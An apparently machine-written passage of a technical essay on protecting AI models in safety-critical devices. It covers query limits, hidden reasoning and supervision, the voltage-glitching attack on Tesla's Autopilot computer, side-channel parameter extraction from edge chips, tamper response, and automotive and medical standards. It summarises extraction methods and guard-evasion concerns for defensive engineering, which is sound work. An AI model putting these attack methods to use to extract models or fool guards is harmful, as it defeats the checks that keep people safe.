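Several of these defences remove information that a guard needs. Suppose a clinic sends any AI outline with a confidence score below 97 per cent to a second reviewer. If the AI's supplier rounds scores to the nearest 10 per cent, 95.5 and 99.9 per cent both appear as 100, and the outline that scored 95.5 no longer gets a second review.

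Hiding a language model's reasoning also makes the model harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run for longer. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable. A guard that checks the proposed action against the plant's state is therefore safer than one that relies on the model's reasoning, though the reasoning may still give an earlier warning.

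Query limits can cause availability failures when the system needs the AI most. Suppose a plant has a limit of 100 queries an hour and normally sends ten. During a fault, it sends one every ten seconds and reaches the limit after about 17 minutes. A detector could also mistake the surge for copying, because many similar requests on a narrow subject are a typical sign of copying. A fleet of identical machines sends such requests even during normal operation.

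Tying reasoning to an unchanged conversation can also make a system slower and more expensive to run, and its answers worse. If a developer's program shortens earlier messages to save space, OpenAI's interface discards the reasoning that followed them, and the model has to work it out again.

The most dangerous conflict comes from the US agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. If the detector wrongly flags a legitimate user, that user gets worse answers without knowing it, and the errors may pass every check the user has. An open refusal is much safer, because a watchdog can detect a missing answer and start the fallback. Suppliers should therefore never alter answers for customers who use them in safety-critical systems.

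The usual remedy is to give full outputs only to authenticated internal components. For example, the clinic's system could work as follows:

1. The guard has its own cryptographic key, which proves its identity to the AI component.
2. The AI component sends the full outline and exact confidence scores to the guard over an encrypted connection.
3. Outside users get only the approved outline, without the scores.
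4. Query limits apply to outside users, while the guard has reserved capacity.
5. If the key expires or the connection fails, the guard treats this as a missing output and starts the fallback.

This removes most of the conflict, as long as no component that can read the full outputs also freely answers questions from outsiders. OpenAI's models could read their full outputs and freely answered outsiders' questions, which is how the July attackers got them to repeat their hidden reasoning.

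The remedy is harder to apply when the guard belongs to a customer. A plant that rents a language model and builds its own guard is an outside user to the supplier. The supplier could verify the plant's identity and give it full outputs under contract, but would then depend on the plant to keep them secret. If the model runs on equipment at the plant, a thief may not need any outputs, because the parameters are stored on that equipment.

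## Taking a model from the device that runs it, and how to prevent it

A supplier that runs its model in a data centre can refuse a suspicious query or close an account. It has no such control over a model inside a car, drone or infusion pump after the sale. Anyone who buys the device, new or used, can open the case and look for the model's parameters.

### The attack on Tesla's driving computer

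On December 27, 2023, three doctoral students from the Technical University of Berlin described how they had broken into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* reports that their tools cost about 600 euros.

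When the computer starts, a security processor checks that the software comes from Tesla before letting it run. The students got past this check and gained full control of the system by voltage glitching, which means briefly lowering a chip's supply voltage to make the chip malfunction. In the abstract of their talk, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they say they could extract any code and user data, along with the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

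Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that the students needed several months to tune their equipment and that encryption prevented them from obtaining some of the data. Keysight thinks any professional hardware laboratory could now easily repeat the attack. It has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells test equipment, but the students' small budget supports the claim.

Not Tesla App's *Security Risks Exposed after Berlin Researchers Uncover 'Elon Mode' in Teslas* reports that the attack requires the bare circuit board and that the students considered it impractical outside a laboratory. This protects a parked car from a passing thief, but if every car of the same type runs the same model, extracting it from one board exposes the model used in all of them. Tesla had not responded publicly when *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*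 appeared soon after the talk.

Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later repeated the attack on Tesla's next computer (*Glitching AP4*). On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded. At about 33 attempts a second, that was one success every six seconds on average. A check that stops 99.5 per cent of attempts is therefore almost useless against someone who can keep trying. The newer computer had no additional protection against the attack, but it came out in 2023, so Tesla had probably finished the design before the students' talk.

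Tesla protects the network's parameters separately. The computer downloads them encrypted and decrypts them only inside the protected memory of its AI accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the network. But the decryption key passes through another processor's memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can extract. They do not report obtaining a decrypted copy of the network. Two deeper keys stay in dedicated hardware and seem safe.

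Voltage glitching also defeated the start-up security of an Nvidia chip found in older Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021, *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*).

### What a chip's emissions reveal

Even if the start-up check works, the chip may leak information while it runs. Its power consumption and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the numbers it processes, which include the model's parameters. An attacker who knows the inputs and measures these variations enough times can sometimes infer the parameters.

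Researchers have extracted parts of models from chips that run AI in cameras, drones and robots. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered parameters from Nvidia's Jetson modules. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the structure of networks running on Google's Edge TPU.

| Study | Chip | Access needed | What the researchers recovered | Accuracy |
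|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Opened device, known network structure | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Exact 16-bit values |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | The same, plus a choice of inputs | 316 parameters from one layer | Exact 8-bit values |
| *TPUXtract* | Edge TPU | Opened device, ability to run other models on it | Type and settings of each layer, but no parameters | 99.91% |
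| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the chip, choice of inputs | First layer of a two-layer network | All 288 weights |

These are small parts of a model, since the network in *BarraCUDA* has millions of parameters. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers needed ten days of measurements, followed by about six minutes of computing per parameter. At that rate, 9,564 parameters take 40 days and five million take 57 years, although many computers can share the work. The researchers say a full extraction is beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

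Some of the same researchers have since found reasons to doubt this. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements and tried to copy complete trained networks. A copy that performed as well as the original took 5,000 measurements for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For a network with 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

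Rounding causes part of the difficulty. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. Adding 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which of the two the chip added. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering a model's exact parameters under realistic conditions is still an unsolved problem.

An attacker may not need all of a model's parameters. An approximate copy takes far fewer measurements and can still help the attacker design misleading inputs. *Kraken* points out that many developers start from a public model and change only a small share of its parameters, so only that share is secret. The paper also reports detecting emissions from a desktop graphics card 100 cm away, through glass. This was an exploratory test of leakage, and it doesn't show that anyone can copy a whole model from that distance.

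Nvidia acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised users to prevent physical access to their devices. This is reasonable advice for a factory, but it doesn't help a carmaker when the attacker is a customer, who already has physical access to the car.

### Protections and what they cost

Berghoff and colleagues recommend combining protective measures at different levels. For a model inside a device, there are seven main ones.

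In a verified start-up, each program checks the digital signature of the next before running it, beginning with a program built permanently into the chip. Engineers can make the check harder to defeat by repeating it and by refusing to continue if any result is unclear. Ordinary safety hardware isn't a substitute for these checks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) includes examples of processors that run the same program twice in parallel and compare the results. Researchers have defeated such processors with deliberate faults, even though they were certified for the most critical automotive functions.

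Encrypted storage protects the model if somebody removes the memory chip. The device still has to decrypt the parameters before using them, so the model is only as secure as the key.

Hardware key storage keeps a key in a slot that programs can use but not read. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend these slots wherever possible, because the keys they could extract from Tesla's computer had passed through ordinary processor memory.

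Isolated execution runs the model in a part of the chip whose memory the main operating system can't read, so an attacker who takes over the operating system still can't copy the decrypted parameters. However, the isolated part needs its own memory and access to the AI accelerator. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for language models on devices with Arm processors, reduces this overhead by adjusting the amount of protected memory as needed and letting protected and ordinary programs take turns on the accelerator.

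This kind of protection may need a long research programme. Respondents in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) rated isolated computing and managing keys for model parameters as highly important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Only 53 experts took part, and each rated only a few topics.

Debug ports give engineers direct access to a device's memory during development. If the maker leaves one open, an attacker has no reason to measure emissions. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on car components and found that seven used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, while four attacked an encryption calculation. Makers should disable these ports, or require strong authentication on any that repair shops need, before paying for less common protections.

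Tamper response uses sensors to detect an opened case or an abnormal voltage, then locks the device or erases its keys. It can work well against a slow attack on a device that still has power, but an ordinary fault can also trigger it.

Countermeasures against emissions include shielding the device, adding noise and performing the calculations in random order. Many require changes to the chip. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) developed a countermeasure for Edge TPUs already on the market. They train several versions of a layer, with different parameters but similar accuracy, and the device picks one at random for each calculation. An attacker's measurements then mix the emissions from several sets of parameters.

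They tested this on an image classifier with three versions of each of its first two layers:

| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 19.5 ms | 62.0 ms |
| Model size | 5.46 MB | 5.69 MB |
| Accuracy | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Estimated energy per image | 39 mJ | 124 mJ |

The energy figures are rough estimates that assume the chip constantly draws 2 watts, as its published efficiency implies. The extra time comes mainly from running all three versions of a layer and discarding two of the results. Training also took 2.7 times as long. A standard statistical measure of leakage fell by 71 per cent in the first layer and 49 per cent in the second, but an attacker with enough measurements might still succeed.

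### When a protection stops the device

Like any other safeguard, these measures belong in the hazard analysis, because they can make the model unavailable as well as keep it confidential. For example, a device that loses its key can't decrypt the model.

Suppose a drug pump's tamper sensor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, and each alarm erases the key. A fleet of 10,000 pumps running continuously would have about 876 false alarms a year. If the fallback holds the prescribed rate and fails one time in 1,000, dangerous failures occur at 10⁻⁵ × 0.001, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if the fallback program needs the same key, it fails every time and the rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times higher. The guard and the fallback should therefore run without any key that the tamper response can erase, and they usually contain little worth stealing.

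The tamper response should also depend on what the device is doing. A pump that detects tampering during treatment could sound an alarm, finish the treatment safely on its fallback and erase the key only after a nurse disconnects the patient. This delay gives a thief more time, but a stolen pump with no patient connected can erase its key immediately. The pump therefore needs a reliable way to detect whether a patient is connected, and the safety case has to cover that check.

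Keys can also become unusable without any alarm, for example when a memory cell wears out or a certificate expires. A second copy in separate hardware protects against a worn cell but not an expired certificate, which could stop every device in a fleet at the same time. The maker can stagger the expiry dates and have each device check its keys well before it needs them. A car should check them before it leaves its parking space, when refusing to start is only an inconvenience.

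Delay is easier to plan for because engineers can measure it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms to process each one. The unprotected classifier in *No TPU Left Behind* takes 19.5 ms per picture, which meets that deadline, but the protected one takes 62.0 ms and misses it. The protected classifier would keep up at 15 pictures a second, but a car travelling at 15 m/s would then move a metre between pictures instead of half a metre. Engineers should include the protection in their timing calculations before they choose the chip. They can also protect only the most exposed layers, as in that paper, or use a faster chip.

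Random selection creates extra work for certifiers too. With three versions of each of two layers, the device can run 3 × 3 = 9 different networks, and a proof or test result for one doesn't automatically apply to the others. With three versions of each of ten layers, it can run 59,049 networks. For a component that needs proof of its behaviour, shielding may be a better choice because it leaves the network unchanged.

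Certifiers need to see the model they are approving, which a maker can arrange at its own premises. They also need to know that the device sold to customers runs the same model. The device can output a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's parameters that changes if anyone alters them. The certifier can then compare fingerprints without extracting the model.

Secrecy is a more serious problem after an accident. The Berlin students note that the security protecting Tesla's models from competitors also keeps others from camera recordings that could help crash investigators. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), which relays a Washington Post report, describes a lawsuit in which Tesla said data about a crash could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory to an independent hacker,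 who found key data within minutes.

Investigators shouldn't have to rely on a hacker or on the company they are investigating to read crash records. Makers can encrypt the records and the model parameters with different keys. An independent body could then hold the key to the records and release it after an accident, while the parameters stay secret. This adds a key that someone could steal, but it would expose recordings rather than the model, and only one vehicle's recordings if each vehicle has its own key.

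### Assuming that someone will steal the model

These measures make theft slower and more expensive, but a maker can't expect them to prevent it for the life of a product. Suppose a million cars carry the same model, and the chance that someone extracts it from any given car is one in a million per year. Over ten years, the maker should expect about ten thefts, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. A single theft is enough to release the model to everyone. Engineers should therefore design the system to stay safe after its model has leaked.

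The first requirement is a guard that still works when the attacker knows the model. A Simplex monitor already meets this requirement. A guard that is itself a neural network is harder to defend, because someone who extracts both networks can search for inputs that fool both at once. Developers can test for this weakness by giving a red team the model and the guard's full design, then measuring the guard's detection coverage on the inputs the team finds. A guard that does well only while its design is secret shouldn't count towards hazard coverage.

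Each device should also have its own key. The key that the Berlin students extracted identifies one Tesla computer, so Tesla could block it without affecting other cars. If all the cars shared a key, a thief could impersonate any of them, and Tesla would have to update the whole fleet to replace the key. Separate keys do not protect the model itself any better, because the decrypted parameters are the same in every car.

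Finally, the maker must be able to update the device. Retraining the model may make some of a thief's misleading inputs useless, but others will probably still work on the new version, so an update can't replace a good guard. Updates also create a conflict between security and safety, because a device should refuse old software with known weaknesses but still be able to return to the old version if the new one is faulty. It can do both by keeping the previous version until the new one has worked for a set period, then permanently blocking the old one.

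Even if theft is likely, protection can delay it, which has commercial value and gives the maker time to improve the guard. More importantly, some protections also help keep people safe. Breier and Hou point out that an owner may attack their own car to remove a speed limiter or disable a safety monitor, which endangers other people. Verified start-up helps prevent this by keeping the approved guard in place, so it should take priority over measures that only hide the parameters. A safety engineer has good reason to leave out any of those measures that make the device less available.

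### What the rules require

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires a threat analysis and risk assessment. Manufacturers identify what needs protection, how someone could attack it and what harm could follow. They then rate the harm and the feasibility of each attack, combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to assess the vehicle's risks and have a system for managing cybersecurity before the vehicle can be approved. They must consider threats such as extracted keys, leftover debug ports and altered hardware.

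The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. Breier and Hou examined its three example methods and found that two of them give every attack that needs physical access the lowest rating, however weak the device is. The third adds up points for difficulty, and its result depends heavily on whether someone has already published the attack. Applied to the Tesla attack, it might give these scores:

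| Factor | First attacker | Someone repeating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 (up to six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Inside knowledge | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Access to a unit | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 27 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

Tesla's hardware is equally strong in both columns. Breier and Hou therefore propose rating the second attacker and giving a manufacturer no credit for a chip's resistance without evidence of it. If a successful attack could cause major harm and would affect more than one vehicle, they want that evidence to come from tests. This is sensible for products that stay on the road for well over a decade, though it would add to the cost of each new component.

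The standard also rates harm mainly from the point of view of road users. A stolen model counts as a safety problem only if the theft gives someone a way to cause physical harm. Manufacturers can choose to add categories for their own losses.

Medical regulators likewise focus on whether a device stays safe and secure. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide updates, and list the device's software components. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires software developers to take information security into account and to specify protection against unauthorised access. Neither law specifically requires a manufacturer to keep a model's parameters secret, so the maker of an infusion pump has to show whether a leaked model would endanger patients.
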